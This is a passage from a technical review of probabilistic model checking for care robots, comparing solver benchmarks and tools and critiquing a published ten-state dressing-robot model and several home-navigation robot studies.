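Optimistic value iteration saves some of the work. It first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks whether the guess holds. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend it as a sensible default. In Storm, neither interval iteration nor the optimistic method produced a wrong answer on the 80 problems. In mcsta, interval iteration produced 12 wrong answers and the optimistic method two, even though both algorithms are proven sound. Hartmanns and colleagues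 attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that merges loops.

The other two methods are exact in theory, but programs usually run them with rounded decimals. On the model from the previous section with two rows of states, policy iteration in Storm is reliable for rows of up to 20 states and Gurobi for rows of up to 18. On longer rows, both return about 0.5 when the correct answer is 2/3. Using exact fractions avoids this error, but the tools then solve fewer problems, as the table shows.

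The ranking reverses on a separate set of 200 models from runtime monitoring, which assesses how risky it is to let a system continue, given its sensor readings so far. These models contain many transitions back to the initial state. Value iteration did clearly worse on them than the other two methods, and many of its answers were wrong. A care robot that checks its own safety while it works would have to solve much the same problem, so its developers shouldn't assume that the usual default will be adequate.

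Run times also depend on details that have nothing to do with the mathematics. Processing the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. Hartmanns and colleagues also repeated some runs on a range of machines. For more than ten problems, it was not unusual for two algorithms to differ by 30 per cent on one machine and hardly at all on another. A 20 per cent speed-up on a handful of models is therefore weak evidence that a new method is faster.

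### Building and storing the model

All those solving times exclude the time spent building the model. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on a tool competition, QComp 2023, that measured this step separately. The organisers took 229 benchmarks without continuous-time behaviour and gave each tool 30 minutes on a 16-core machine with 128 GB of memory. For 25 benchmarks, every tool ran out of time or lacked a necessary feature. Of the other 204, Storm's standard engine built the models for 202 and the Modest toolset for 194.

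Most tools took roughly the same time, except for an experimental version of Momba, a Python library for such models, which spreads the work over several cores. It was on average 9.1 times as fast as the same engine on one core, and it was faster than every other tool on large models.

Memory use differed more. Momba's original engine takes at least 16 bytes for each variable, whereas Storm packs variables into as few bits as they need. The home robot from the previous section has 13 variables. At 16 bytes per variable, its 553 million states would take up 115 GB. Packed into 30 bits per state, they would take up about 2 GB, and the transitions would add 26.5 GB. The full model would not fit into the 16 GB that Hartmanns and colleagues allowed, but it might fit into the competition machine's memory.

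When a model does not fit in memory, a tool can keep it on disk while solving it. Of the 19 tools in the competition, only mcsta's description mentions this. The competition did not test how much disk storage increases the size of model that can be solved. None of the descriptions mentions graphics processors.

A tool can also save a finished model to a file so that no tool has to build it again. Existing file formats are slow, and most work with only one tool. In *UMB*, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) introduce a binary format that PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read. They tested it on 36 standard models, with four cores and 32 GB of memory. Loading a UMB file was much faster than rebuilding the model from its program or reading Storm's text format. UMB files are about as large as Storm's text files. Compressing them saves space but makes writing them considerably slower.

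The format is particularly useful for models that have no compact description. The UMB developers generated a random model and wrote it out state by state in PRISM's language. PRISM read the version with 10,000 states in seconds but could not read the one with 100,000 states within an hour. It takes only seconds to handle compact programs that describe tens of millions of states. A model whose probabilities come from a table of one resident's sensor records may resemble the random model more than a compact program.

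Sharing files also lets engineers combine two tools' strengths. For a model of an attack on Bitcoin, Storm built 11,475 states, merged equivalent ones to leave 7,551, and wrote the file, all in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Mcsta then checked a time-bounded property in 13 seconds. Storm alone had not produced a result after 2 minutes because it lacks the algorithm that suits this model.

### Decision diagrams

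Researchers stored the largest models they have solved as decision diagrams rather than as lists of states. As a list, a Bluetooth model with $10^{10}$ states would need 480 GB for its transitions, assuming the same 48 bytes per state as for the home robot.

A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. For example, a table showing whether an even number of 30 light switches are on would need over a billion entries, one for each combination of settings. A decision diagram needs at most two nodes per switch, 59 in all, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. In a probabilistic model, the variables describe the current state and the next one, and the end points of the diagram hold transition probabilities. The tool can calculate directly on the diagram. This works for the Bluetooth models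 because the same rules and probabilities recur throughout the state space, so many branches merge.

QComp 2023 included a direct test on stochastic games. One version of PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, uses decision diagrams, while Tempest, an extension of Storm, lists the states. The times include both building and solving the model.

| Benchmark | States | Decision diagrams | List of states |
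|---|---|---|---|
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | 110.8 s | out of time |
| investors | 14,569,251 | 62.8 s | 171.2 s |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 4.0 s | 101.3 s |
| avoid | 1,436,404 | 240.8 s | 12.9 s |
| BigMec | 50,003 | 45.8 s | 12.7 s |

With decision diagrams, the "avoid" game took twice as long as a game with twelve times as many states. But the table compares two programs as well as two ways of storing states. PRISM-games also has a version that lists the states, and it was slower than the decision-diagram version on all five games. It took 50.1 seconds on "hallway_human" and 290.4 seconds on "BigMec", and ran out of time or memory on the other three. Tempest's faster times on "avoid" and "BigMec" may therefore be due more to the program than to listing the states.

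The diagrams help less if the tool uses them only to build the model and then converts the result into a list. One of Storm's engines works this way. In the competition, it was rarely faster than mcsta's ordinary engine, even on large models, and it ran out of memory on four benchmarks.

### Merging states and skipping them

Bisimulation merging preserves the answer, but for almost all of the 80 problems, Hartmanns and colleagues found that looking for bisimilar states took more time than the smaller model saved. Merging also saved no time in another experiment, on a Markov chain of 18.8 million states that describes a circuit built from unreliable parts. Storm took 1,055 seconds without merging and 1,056 seconds with it.

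A simpler reduction did better. If a robot always returns to the hall after closing a drawer, the state "drawer closed" has the same value as the hall, so the tool can drop it. With this reduction, mcsta solved many of the problems considerably faster, although it could solve one fewer overall.

Measured probabilities are rarely equal enough for bisimulation, so Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (*Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, 2026) looked for states that remain equivalent however the probabilities change, provided that no new transitions appear. They proved that if two states remain equivalent under all sufficiently small changes of this kind, they remain equivalent under every such change. Their algorithm finds these states quickly and produced useful reductions in their experiments.

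The condition is strict, though, because two different states qualify only if they have the same labels and all the states that can follow either of them are equivalent to one another. The random outcome of the next step so can't affect anything the requirement mentions. The two errands with success rates of 0.90 and 0.91 still don't qualify if the requirement distinguishes success from failure. The method is safe for uncertain data because it merges states only where the data can't affect the result.

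Path shortcutting uses the requirement from the start. If we only need to know whether dressing finishes in the five-state dressing model, the tool can delete "snag" and add direct transitions from "dressing" to recovery, with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and to an abort, with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The smaller model has the same probability of finishing, but we can no longer use it to calculate how often the sleeve snags.

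*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* applies this to Markov chains, with four cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 runs of each test. The most convincing gain is on the circuit model, where shortcutting removed 10.9 million of the 18.8 million states and cut the total time from 1,065 to 494 seconds. The paper's headline speed-up, 18 times over Storm on a contract-signing protocol, came from other preparation, such as removing labels irrelevant to the property being checked. Storm took 6.74 seconds, and the paper's program took 0.37 seconds with shortcutting and 0.34 seconds without it.

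Deleting a state can even slow the analysis down by adding transitions. If 100 transitions lead into a state and 100 lead out of it, deleting it can replace those 200 transitions with 10,000. In a leader-election protocol, shortcutting removed 17 states, but the number of transitions rose from 5,268 to 132,103 and the total time rose from 0.04 to 0.44 seconds.

With partial exploration, the tool builds only the states that it is reasonably likely to reach, and assumes that the value of every other state could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that the dressing robot counts its snags without an upper limit, which makes the state space infinite. At a recovery rate of 0.8, the chance of getting through ten snags and starting an eleventh attempt is $0.144^{10}$, or about four in a billion. If the tool stops there, the missing states can change the answer by at most that much. The method helps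 only when most of the probability stays within a small part of the model. If a robot wanders all over the home, there may be few states to leave out, and Hartmanns and colleagues note that partial exploration makes some models slower to solve.

Tools can also divide the calculation into pieces. Storm can find groups of states that the system never returns to after leaving them, then solve the groups in reverse order. This automates what an engineer does when splitting a task into stages. It raised the number of the 80 problems that exact policy iteration could solve from 27 to 50. The whole model still has to fit into memory. None of the ten categories of QComp 2023 was for compositional checking in the stronger sense, where the tool checks components separately and never builds the combined model.

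Partial order reduction also looks promising for a home where several things happen independently. If the robot charging and the person making tea don't affect each other, their order usually doesn't matter, and a tool could keep just one order. Early prototypes produced large savings on some models, but according to Hartmanns and colleagues, no widely used probabilistic model checker offers the technique.

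### Deadlines and SYMAR

Counting minutes multiplied the size of the home robot's model by 60. Tools for timed models can avoid this by grouping a range of clock readings into one state and splitting the range only where the timing matters. Finding where to split takes most of the computation.

*Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small model that works equally well as a care example. A robot sends an alert that reaches a daughter with probability 0.6 and a nurse with probability 0.4. The daughter can help only if the robot sends the alert at once, and the nurse only if the robot waits exactly one hour. The robot's best choice is to send it at once, which gives a 0.6 chance of help. But if the model doesn't record when the robot sent the alert, the tool can conclude only that the chance is between 0 and 1.

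PRISM's most capable existing method treats this uncertainty as a stochastic game. It splits the states after the alert by when the alert was sent and rebuilds the transitions that lead to them. Each split can require further splits in earlier states. The new method, SYMAR, keeps the states whole and attaches a small table to each one. For the moment before the alert, the table contains 0.6 for sending at once, 0.4 for sending after an hour and 0 for any other time. SYMAR also searches forward from the initial state, so it works out these tables in detail only where they can affect the answer.

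Bryce and colleagues ran both methods on PRISM's timed benchmarks, three times each, with a limit of 20 minutes and 2 GB of memory. The table shows some of the results, including ones that favour the older method. Deadlines are in each model's own time units.

| Benchmark | Older method: states | Older method: time | SYMAR: search nodes | SYMAR: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message receipt protocol, deadline 524 | 53,221 | 55.35 s | 8 | 0.51 s |
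| Message receipt protocol, deadline 526 | 2,113 | 0.42 s | no search needed | 0.50 s |
| FireWire, deadline 5,000 | 4,463 | 1.37 s | 37 | 0.79 s |
| FireWire, deadline 15,000 | 86,380 | 234.70 s | 37 | 2.43 s |
| Shared network channel, deadline 3,000 | none | over 20 min | 32 | 29.65 s |
| Shared network channel, 8 collisions | 818,273 | 24.61 s | 644 | 26.62 s |

SYMAR's best result, a speed-up of 108 times, comes from the first row, where the deadline is 524 and the older method needs 242 rounds of splitting. The speed-up disappears in the second row, where the deadline is only two units later, because the older method then needs no splitting.

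The FireWire results are more consistent. When the deadline triples, SYMAR's search stays at 37 nodes, while the older method's model grows almost twentyfold. Comparing 37 with 86,380 exaggerates the difference in work, though, because SYMAR avoids most of the refinement of a timed model but still has to build one. Before searching, it solves a coarse version of the whole timed model to get its first bounds. That version has 26,171 states for the longest FireWire deadline, and in the last row this preparation takes 98 per cent of SYMAR's time.

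If the timing matters in only a few places, SYMAR could help an engineer find out whether a robot delivers tablets within 30 minutes. The tables would need many more entries if the person's behaviour changed from minute to minute.

### How care models differ from the benchmarks

By these standards, a simplified care model is small. The home-robot model has 324,000 states when its clock is removed and its facts are only counted. In the path-shortcutting experiments, Storm took about 16 seconds on a Markov chain of similar size, a model of a web-anonymity protocol with 359,622 states. That is fast enough for design work but far too slow for a robot that has to replan while someone is walking towards it.

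The full version has 553 million states, about 29 times as many as the circuit model that took Storm 1,055 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of states, solving it would take nearly nine hours on a machine with enough memory. This estimate is rough because the number of updates depends on the model's loops, and the circuit experiment also included reading a large text file.

The tools benefit from the repeated structure and short descriptions of both benchmarks, neither of which describes a person. The circuit has identical parts, the protocol's participants all follow the same rules, and an engineer can describe either in a short program. A decision diagram for the home robot stays small if the chance of a successful handover depends only on which of four fatigue levels the person has, because it then stores just four values for that chance. If researchers estimate the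 chance separately for every combination of fatigue, place and the eight yes/no facts, there are $4 \times 30 \times 256 = 30{,}720$ values. Nearly all will differ slightly, and the diagram needs at least one end point for each different value. Rounding to the nearest tenth would leave at most 11 different values, but the engineer would have to justify how much this changes the model.

The kinds of model most needed for assistive care have the least benchmark evidence. QComp 2023 used 229 benchmarks to compare how fast tools build ordinary models, but only three for POMDPs, which can represent a person's hidden intentions. For models with uncertain probabilities, the competition report describes the available software but does not compare its speed. It concludes that tool support for such advanced models "is in its infancy today".

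A different competition covers continuous movement, such as that of a dressing robot's arm. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, present its 2025 results for systems with random behaviour. They introduce three new tools and a benchmark based on a water distribution network. They also simplified several existing benchmarks because some of the tools had not been directly comparable before. To find out which of these tools could handle a robot arm and a moving sleeve, a developer would first have to build a benchmark for that task.

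## Case study: a dressing robot modelled in ten states

No competition has a benchmark for a dressing robot, but Rafiq and colleagues published a model of one in April 2025, along with the PRISM program that defines it. Any of the tools in the previous section could solve it easily. It is more useful as a test of modelling effort and validity, because it is small enough to check by hand.

The model covers one hazard, a garment snagging on the wearer. A low-level controller moves the robot's arm and monitors the forces, while the model represents only the stage the task has reached.

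| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| 0. Dressing | carry on ($p_9$), notice a potential snag ($p_2$), undetected escalation (the rest) |
| 1. Potential snag | keep watching ($p_3$), respond ($p_4$), undetected escalation (the rest) |
| 2. Undetected escalation | abort |
| 3. Dressing complete | move home |
| 4. Choosing a response | ask the wearer ($p_5$), recover alone ($p_6$), abort (the rest) |
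| 5. Wearer asked to help | snag fixed ($1-p_8$), choose again ($p_8$) |
| 6. Recovering alone | snag fixed ($p_7$), try again ($1-p_7$), abort when the attempts run out |
| 7. Snag fixed | dressing |
| 8. Abort | move home |
| 9. Move home | stay there ($p_{10}$), start dressing again ($1-p_{10}$) |

The full state also includes two counters and a yes/no flag. One counter advances with every step in states 0 and 1, and the dressing is treated as complete when it reaches its limit. The other counts failed attempts to recover alone. The flag records whether the arm has finished its movement. In the published settings both counters stop at 2, so the variables allow at most $10 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 180$ combinations. Limits of 40 would allow at most 33,620, still fewer than in many of the benchmarks.

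The probabilities illustrate the method and were not measured on a robot. Rafiq and colleagues let four of them range from 0 to 1. They give $p_2$ a range of 0.06 to 0.07 in one run of the tool but set it to 0.9 in a later analysis. The model has no separate states for pain, collisions or sudden movements by the wearer.

Five requirements accompany the model. The two main ones are

$$P_{\le 0.1}[F\ \textit{abort}] \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\ge 0.9}[F\ \textit{complete}]$$

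The dressing should also finish within its time limit with probability at least 0.95. The remaining two requirements limit the expected cost of undetected escalation and reward the robot for fixing snags. The concerns come from a hazard analysis, but Rafiq and colleagues do not explain how they chose 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95.

### From the chain to a formula

Rafiq and colleagues use parametric model checking so that the robot can reassess its risks while dressing someone. Before the robot is in use, PRISM and PARAM, a tool for models with unknown probabilities, turn the chain into formulas. During dressing, the robot only has to plug its current estimates into these formulas.

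One way to get such a formula is to delete states one at a time, as in path shortcutting, but with variables in place of some of the probabilities. A loop with probability $\ell$ becomes a factor of $1/(1-\ell)$. The final result is a ratio of two polynomials.

The chain is small enough to do this by hand for undetected escalation, in which a snag gets worse without the robot noticing. The published run sets $p_4 = 0.88$, $p_9 = 0.1$ and both limits to 2, and leaves $p_2$ and $p_3$ as letters. Let $u$ be the probability that undetected escalation ever happens. Then

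$$u = 1.1\,(0.9 - p_2) + p_2\,(0.12 - p_3) + 0.88\,p_2\,u$$

The first term covers escalation straight from normal dressing. At each step this has probability $1 - p_2 - 0.1$, and the robot gets to a second normal step with probability 0.1, hence the factor of 1.1. The second term covers potential snags that the robot notices and then loses track of. In the last term the robot responds to the snag. Whether the response works or the task aborts, the chain eventually returns to its starting point, where the probability is $u$ again. Solving for $u$ gives

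$$u = \frac{0.99 - 0.98\,p_2 - p_2\,p_3}{1 - 0.88\,p_2}$$

Rafiq and colleagues print the same formula with the top and bottom multiplied by −100. Their longer formula, for the probability of fixing a snag, also agrees with a hand calculation at the values tried here. With $p_2 = 0.9$, $p_4 = 0.7$, $p_5 = 0.65$ and perfect recovery, both give 0.699.

During dressing, the robot updates its estimates from sensor readings and the wearer's messages and recalculates $u$. If $u$ exceeds 0.5, the controller makes the arm yield to pressure or aborts the task. Rafiq and colleagues say recalculating $u$ takes minimal computation, which is plausible for a few multiplications and a division, though they give no timings. With only 180 combinations, rerunning the model checker would probably be fast enough too, but a formula would save more time on a larger chain.

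### A negative probability of failure

At $p_2 = 0.9$ and $p_3 = 0.3$, the formula gives −0.78. Rafiq and colleagues say it is valid when $88p_2 - 100 > 0$, and that they otherwise clip results to between 0 and 1. But no probability can meet that condition, because it requires $p_2$ to be greater than 1.13.

The main problem is that Rafiq and colleagues evaluate the formula for values of $p_2$ and $p_3$ from 0 to 1, although it makes sense only for $p_2$ up to 0.9 and $p_3$ up to 0.12. After a potential snag, the chain assigns probability $p_3$ to continued watching, 0.88 to a response and the remainder, $0.12 - p_3$, to escalation. If $p_3 = 0.3$, the probability of escalation is −0.18.

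Clipping makes this dangerous because it turns −0.78 into 0. If a robot estimated $p_3$ and $p_4$ separately, the estimates could add up to more than 1, and the robot could then calculate the risk of undetected escalation as zero. PRISM normally rejects negative probabilities when it builds a model, but a formula worked out in advance has no such check. The robot should estimate the probabilities of the three outcomes together, so that they always add up to 1, and treat any result outside the range 0 to 1 as an error.

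Within the valid range, the formula also contradicts Rafiq and colleagues' claim that the danger is greatest where detection is weak and $p_3$ is close to 1. At $p_2 = 0.5$, $u$ falls from 0.89 when $p_3 = 0$ to 0.80 when $p_3 = 0.1$. It falls as $p_3$ rises because a robot that is still monitoring a potential snag when time runs out counts as having completed the dressing. The formula does support their other conclusion, that better detection lowers the risk.

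The cost analysis adds a second, much stricter threshold. It multiplies $u$ by a penalty of 10 and raises an alert at a cost of 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03, whereas the threshold in the probability analysis is 0.5, below which any value is classed as safe. The cost also includes only the first undetected escalation, although the chain can restart and escalate again. If $u$ is 0.8, the expected number of escalations before the dressing is complete is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so the expected cost is 40 rather than 8.

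### Completion after any number of aborts

Rafiq and colleagues derive formulas for undetected escalation and for fixing snags, but they report no results for the two main requirements. These results are easy to calculate from the published program. The figures below use their values from the analysis of mitigation rewards ($p_2 = 0.9$, $p_4 = 0.7$, $p_5 = 0.65$) and take the rest from the settings for the longer formula ($p_3 = 0.1$, $p_6 = 0.05$, $p_9 = 0.1$, $p_{10} = 0.8$, limits of 2). They also rest on the assumption that every attempt by the robot or the wearer to fix a snag works.

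| Requirement | Probability in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ever abort: at most 0.1 | 0.66 | fails |
| Eventually complete: at least 0.9 | 1 | passes |
| Complete before any abort: at least 0.9 (not in the published set) | 0.34 | fails |
| Complete within the time limit: at least 0.95 | 0 | fails |

The second row passes because after an abort the robot moves home, waits and starts again, as often as necessary. As long as each new start has some chance of success, the probability of eventually completing the dressing is 1, however small that chance is. The requirement would still pass if the number of dressing steps rose from 2 to 40 and the other values stayed the same, even though the chance of getting from the start to completion without either a snag response or an undetected escalation would be about 4 in $10^{38}$.

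Rafiq and colleagues allow $p_{10}$, the probability of staying at home, to be anything from 0.9 to 1, and the probability of completion also jumps at the upper end of this range. It is 1 when $p_{10}$ is 0.999, because the robot eventually tries again, but drops to 0.34 when $p_{10}$ is exactly 1, because the robot never does.

The third row asks what a wearer would more likely want to know. PCTL can express it with the operator $U$, for "until":

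$$P_{\ge 0.9}[\,\neg\textit{abort}\ U\ \textit{complete}\,]$$

This requirement means that, with probability at least 0.9, no abort happens before the dressing is complete. In a model where each run ends in either completion or an abort, it would be equivalent to the limit of 0.1 on the probability of an abort, and the engineer would need only one of the two.

The robot fails the abort requirement even with perfect recovery, because many aborts have other causes. With $p_5 = 0.65$ and $p_6 = 0.05$, the robot aborts 30 per cent of the time when it chooses a response, without asking for help or trying anything. In addition, 20 per cent of potential snags escalate undetected, and all of these end in an abort.

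If the deadline in the requirement is the program's limit on dressing steps, the zero in the last row is an off-by-one error. The counter reaches the limit only on the last permitted step, and the chain needs one more step to enter "dressing complete".

The reward for fixing snags has a different flaw. It depends on the probability that the robot ever fixes one, so a robot that never snags a sleeve scores 0. The useful figure is the probability that the robot fixes a snag once one has occurred.

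Rafiq and colleagues also conclude that strong autonomous recovery can make up for a wearer who is unable to help. At the values above, the formula gives little support for this. If the robot's own attempts always work and the wearer's never do, the probability of ever fixing a snag is 0.32. In the opposite case it is 0.68. The robot chooses to work alone only 5 per cent of the time, so its skill has little influence. It could make up for the wearer only if $p_6$ were higher or if the robot tried on its own after the wearer failed.

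### Two retries or forty

The paper's text allows 40 autonomous attempts and refers to powers of $p_7$ up to $p_7^{40}$, but the formula in its appendix stops at $p_7^2$ because the published run allows only two attempts. If each attempt worked with probability 0.5, a quarter of snags would remain unresolved after two attempts, compared with about one in a trillion after forty.

The number 40 may come from the robot's real controller. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) tested that controller on two healthy colleagues with deliberately induced snags. The controller gave up after 40 seconds rather than 40 attempts. Working alone, the robot freed 20 snags in 21 attempts. It failed to free three others after 14 attempts in total, an average of fewer than five each.

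These counts also cast doubt on using a single $p_7$. If every freed snag took at least one attempt, 19 of the 23 first attempts worked, but only one of the 12 later ones did. Some snags are probably harder than others. The overall success rate is 20 out of 35, or 0.57. A chain that applied this rate to every attempt would almost never use up forty attempts, but in the trials the robot ran out of time on three of the 23 snags. A state for "first attempt failed", with its own probability, would fit better and add almost no computation, but twelve later attempts are too few to estimate that probability well.

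The program differs from the controller in other ways. After the model's robot fixes a snag, it starts the dressing from the beginning, whereas the real robot continues from where it stopped. The program also never resets its counter of failed attempts, so two failures during one dressing leave no attempts for the next. And once the chain has completed one dressing, the counter of dressing steps stays at its limit, so every later dressing is complete as soon as it starts. An engineer could correct each of these with a line or two of code, but noticing them is harder because the program still runs without errors.

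### How the formulas grow

The published formula for fixing a snag has five variables, with 21 terms in the numerator and 24 in the denominator. With forty attempts instead of two, and no other changes, the numerator would have 173 terms, with coefficients of up to about 14 trillion. Part of this growth comes from expanding the formula. The forty attempts enter it only through $1-(1-p_7)^{40}$, which is short and quick to calculate. A compact form may be much harder to find for a chain with many loops that share states.

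*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways researchers have tried to keep exact formulas manageable. Some choose a better order for deleting states. Others store the formula as a circuit that reuses shared parts, or solve the equations without intermediate fractions.

An MDP makes the problem worse, because its best policy can change with the unknown probabilities. Take the five-state dressing example from the start, and suppose that the robot frees a snag alone with probability $r$ or with the wearer's help with probability $q$. The best probability of finishing is

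$$\frac{0.8}{1 - 0.18\,\max(r, q)}$$

This is one formula where $r$ is larger and another where $q$ is larger. With many such decisions, a tool may have to find many regions and a formula for each.

Chi and colleagues avoid the exact formula. They pick random values $v_1, \dots, v_m$ for the unknown probabilities, solve the model for each set in the usual way, and fit a simple polynomial $g$ to the answers $f(v_i)$. A linear program finds the polynomial with the smallest margin $\lambda$ such that

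$$|\,g(v_i) - f(v_i)\,| \le \lambda \quad \text{for every sample } v_i$$

Enough samples guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that the error is at most $\lambda$ for all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible values. The robot would then evaluate a short polynomial, even if the exact formula were too large to compute.

For care, the exceptions are a serious drawback. Suppose a model has five unknown probabilities and the samples are spread evenly. The corner where all five are in the worst 40 per cent of their ranges makes up only $0.4^5$, or about 1 per cent, of the possibilities. An approximation with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ could be wrong everywhere in that corner and still meet its guarantee. Someone who can't help with snags and is wearing a garment that catches easily might be in that corner. The developers could take more samples there, or have the robot run the full model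 checker before it relies on a reassuring result from the approximation.

Their experiments cover 2,997 benchmarks but focus on a related task, finding the parameter values that give the best or worst result. They compared a sampling-based optimiser with variants of DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter space into smaller boxes. The DIRECT variants solved fewer benchmarks, but where both approaches succeeded, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values. The experiments don't measure how well an approximation would work during dressing.

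### From 146 hazards to 117 formal requirements

The requirements in the ten-state model cover a small part of what can go wrong. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, identified 41 hazards from user errors and 105 from robot errors. For the robot errors, they went through a flow chart of the task and asked at each point what would happen if an output was missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. They rated the severity of each hazard, from annoyance to sprains and worse.

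Delgado Bellamy and colleagues note that even this list leaves out injuries to pets and relatives, as well as long-term effects such as growing dependence on the robot. Their scenario assumes that the user follows the expected sequence. They also studied Baxter, a two-armed robot, whereas the later trials used a single Franka arm.

They warn that an emergency stop, though a standard way to make an industrial robot safe, can harm someone who is halfway into a garment or relying on the robot for balance. The ten-state model gives every abort the same penalty of 5, half the penalty for undetected escalation, whether the robot stops before the sleeve reaches the hand or with the elbow caught.

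Chakraborty and colleagues formalised the requirements from the hazard analysis. They spent part of their ten weeks splitting compound requirements and merging duplicates, which left 117. For example, one recommendation about a user who blocks the robot's path contained three separate requirements. One of these, to pause the arm and remind the user to keep still, was identical to a requirement from another stage of the task.

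The dressing expert spent about ten hours discussing unclear wording, in addition to reviewing all 146 requirements beforehand and checking every formal version. A specialist in the NASA tool also checked every formal version. That is a modest amount of expert time for 117 requirements, but a team without such a specialist would probably need more.

Chakraborty and colleagues give no measurements to support the expert's figure of 0.9 for collision detection. They don't report how often the robot detects a possible collision or how many missed detections a wearer could safely tolerate.

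Nine of the ten requirements with a probability are about communication and decision support. The tenth, on collision detection, is one that Chakraborty and colleagues class under the team's capabilities. None of the 42 safety requirements includes a probability. Much of this requirement set therefore calls for testing or ordinary model checking rather than probabilistic model checking.

Forty-four of the 117 requirements demand an immediate response, which in the formal logic means a response at the same instant as the event that triggers it. A real arm takes time to stop, so a model in which the arm stops instantly can satisfy such a requirement even if the real robot keeps moving long enough to hurt someone. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the logic alone doesn't establish that the robot responds without delay.

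The check for contradictions used the program Kind 2 on one group of related requirements at a time. In the safety category, Kind 2 crashed on one group, ran out of time on two, and found four that can't be satisfied at the first moment because the requirements say too little about how the robot starts. It also ran out of time on several groups in the capabilities category, so the consistency of those groups is unknown. Checking requirements can therefore be a computational bottleneck even before there is a model.

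This check also ignores probabilities. It treats "with probability greater than 0.9" as "always", so it could report a conflict even where the permitted exceptions would allow both requirements to be met. Each of the two conflicts it found involves one of the ten probabilistic requirements. In one conflict, the robot must immediately confirm a command whenever there is ambiguity or risk, but must first use more than one way of communicating when a spoken command is incomplete. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a repair and repeated the check but do not report the result.

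### Several papers about one task

The hazard analysis, the trials, the ten-state model and the formal requirements come from one line of research on dressing and share researchers, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence that this approach works for the task. Sanja Dogramadzi worked on the first three, and Yasmin Rafiq on the last three. If the original hazard analysis missed a hazard, the later work may well have missed it too.

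Rafiq and colleagues call their analysis of the formulas a feasibility baseline. It shows that engineers can describe snag handling as a small Markov chain and reduce it to formulas that a robot can evaluate. The robot's safety remains unproven, since the probabilities are illustrative and no published result covers aborts or completion. One case also can't show how long another team would need, or whether ten states would be enough for trousers, two arms, or a wearer with tremor.

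Probabilistic model checking computed correct results for the chain it was given, so the mistakes in the program are not evidence against the method. They do show the value of publishing a model in full. A reader can find the endless restarts in a ten-state model within an afternoon, but could easily miss the same mistake in a home model with 553 million states. A second team could build its own model of the same task from the hazard list, without looking at the first model. Differences between the two would show how much the results depend on who does the modelling.

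## Case studies: robots that move around a home

The dressing model represented only the stages of one task. A robot that moves around a home shares it with a person who also moves, so its model must include both their positions, and usually the robot's battery level and the time. Researchers have kept such models small in quite different ways.

Two studies use probabilistic models but don't report how large those models are. Hamilton and colleagues plan routes for their home-patrol robot, and *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* models a robot that must attend to a person with memory loss in time, without running down its battery. Two older studies, which report model sizes but don't compute probabilities, check the household rules of Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with one arm and a tray that researchers at the University of Hertfordshire ran in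 a suburban house full of sensors. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) rewrote the rules in a language for modelling teams of people and robots, then used a program to turn the result into input for a model checker. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand.

| Study | States | Solving time | Source of the probabilities | Left out |
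|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | not reported | not reported | a risk level for each connection, with no data source given | the tasks done at each location |
| *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* | not reported | 10 s to under 1 min per query | random movement by the person, with no data source given | interior walls, sensor errors, moves that would cause an immediate collision |
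| Webster and colleagues | 45,272 to 4.6 million | 3 s to 15 min per property | none used in the check | sensor errors, a second person |
| Dixon and colleagues | 130,593 | 6 to 12 s per property | none | the person, delays of up to a minute |

### Keeping the route and the forecast apart

Hamilton and colleagues represent the home as 30 locations joined by connections, each with a length and a risk level. Each risk level stands for the probabilities that the robot gets across ($P_s$), fails and stays where it is for now ($P_r$), or breaks down and ends the mission ($P_f$).

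To plan a trip, the robot first predicts the person's path with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It then raises the risk on every connection where the two might get in each other's way. Two more searches find the robot's shortest route and the route with the best chance of success. PRISM computes the success probability of both, and the robot takes the better one. According to the paper's abstract, model checking estimates the person's movements, but in the algorithm PRISM only evaluates the robot's routes. In one example, the robot's best route has a 97 per cent chance of success, which drops to 40 per cent when the person's predicted path crosses it. A new search then finds a detour with about a 96 per cent chance.

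PRISM's part is small because the route is already fixed. The robot moves along a line of locations, and at each one it keeps trying until it either gets across or breaks down. The probability of arriving is therefore a product over the connections $e$ on the route:

$$P(\text{arrive}) = \prod_{e} \frac{P_s(e)}{P_s(e)+P_f(e)}$$

With ten connections, each with the invented values $P_s = 0.95$, $P_r = 0.04$ and $P_f = 0.01$, this gives 0.90, a calculation simple enough to do on a pocket calculator.

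If nobody else is at home, separating the route search from the check doesn't make the result worse. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, so the best policy of a full MDP is also a single route, which a route search with the right cost function will find.

Planning separately loses information about where the person is. A joint model would pair every position of the robot with every position of the person, which makes 900 combinations. Its best policy could depend on where the person is, and could include waiting for them to pass. The separate planner represents the person only as a fixed penalty on certain connections, and its 96 per cent is the chance of success on that altered map. This figure may be too high if the person goes somewhere unexpected, or too low if they have left by the time the robot arrives, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real chance of success.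 The route is also not guaranteed to be the best response to a moving person.

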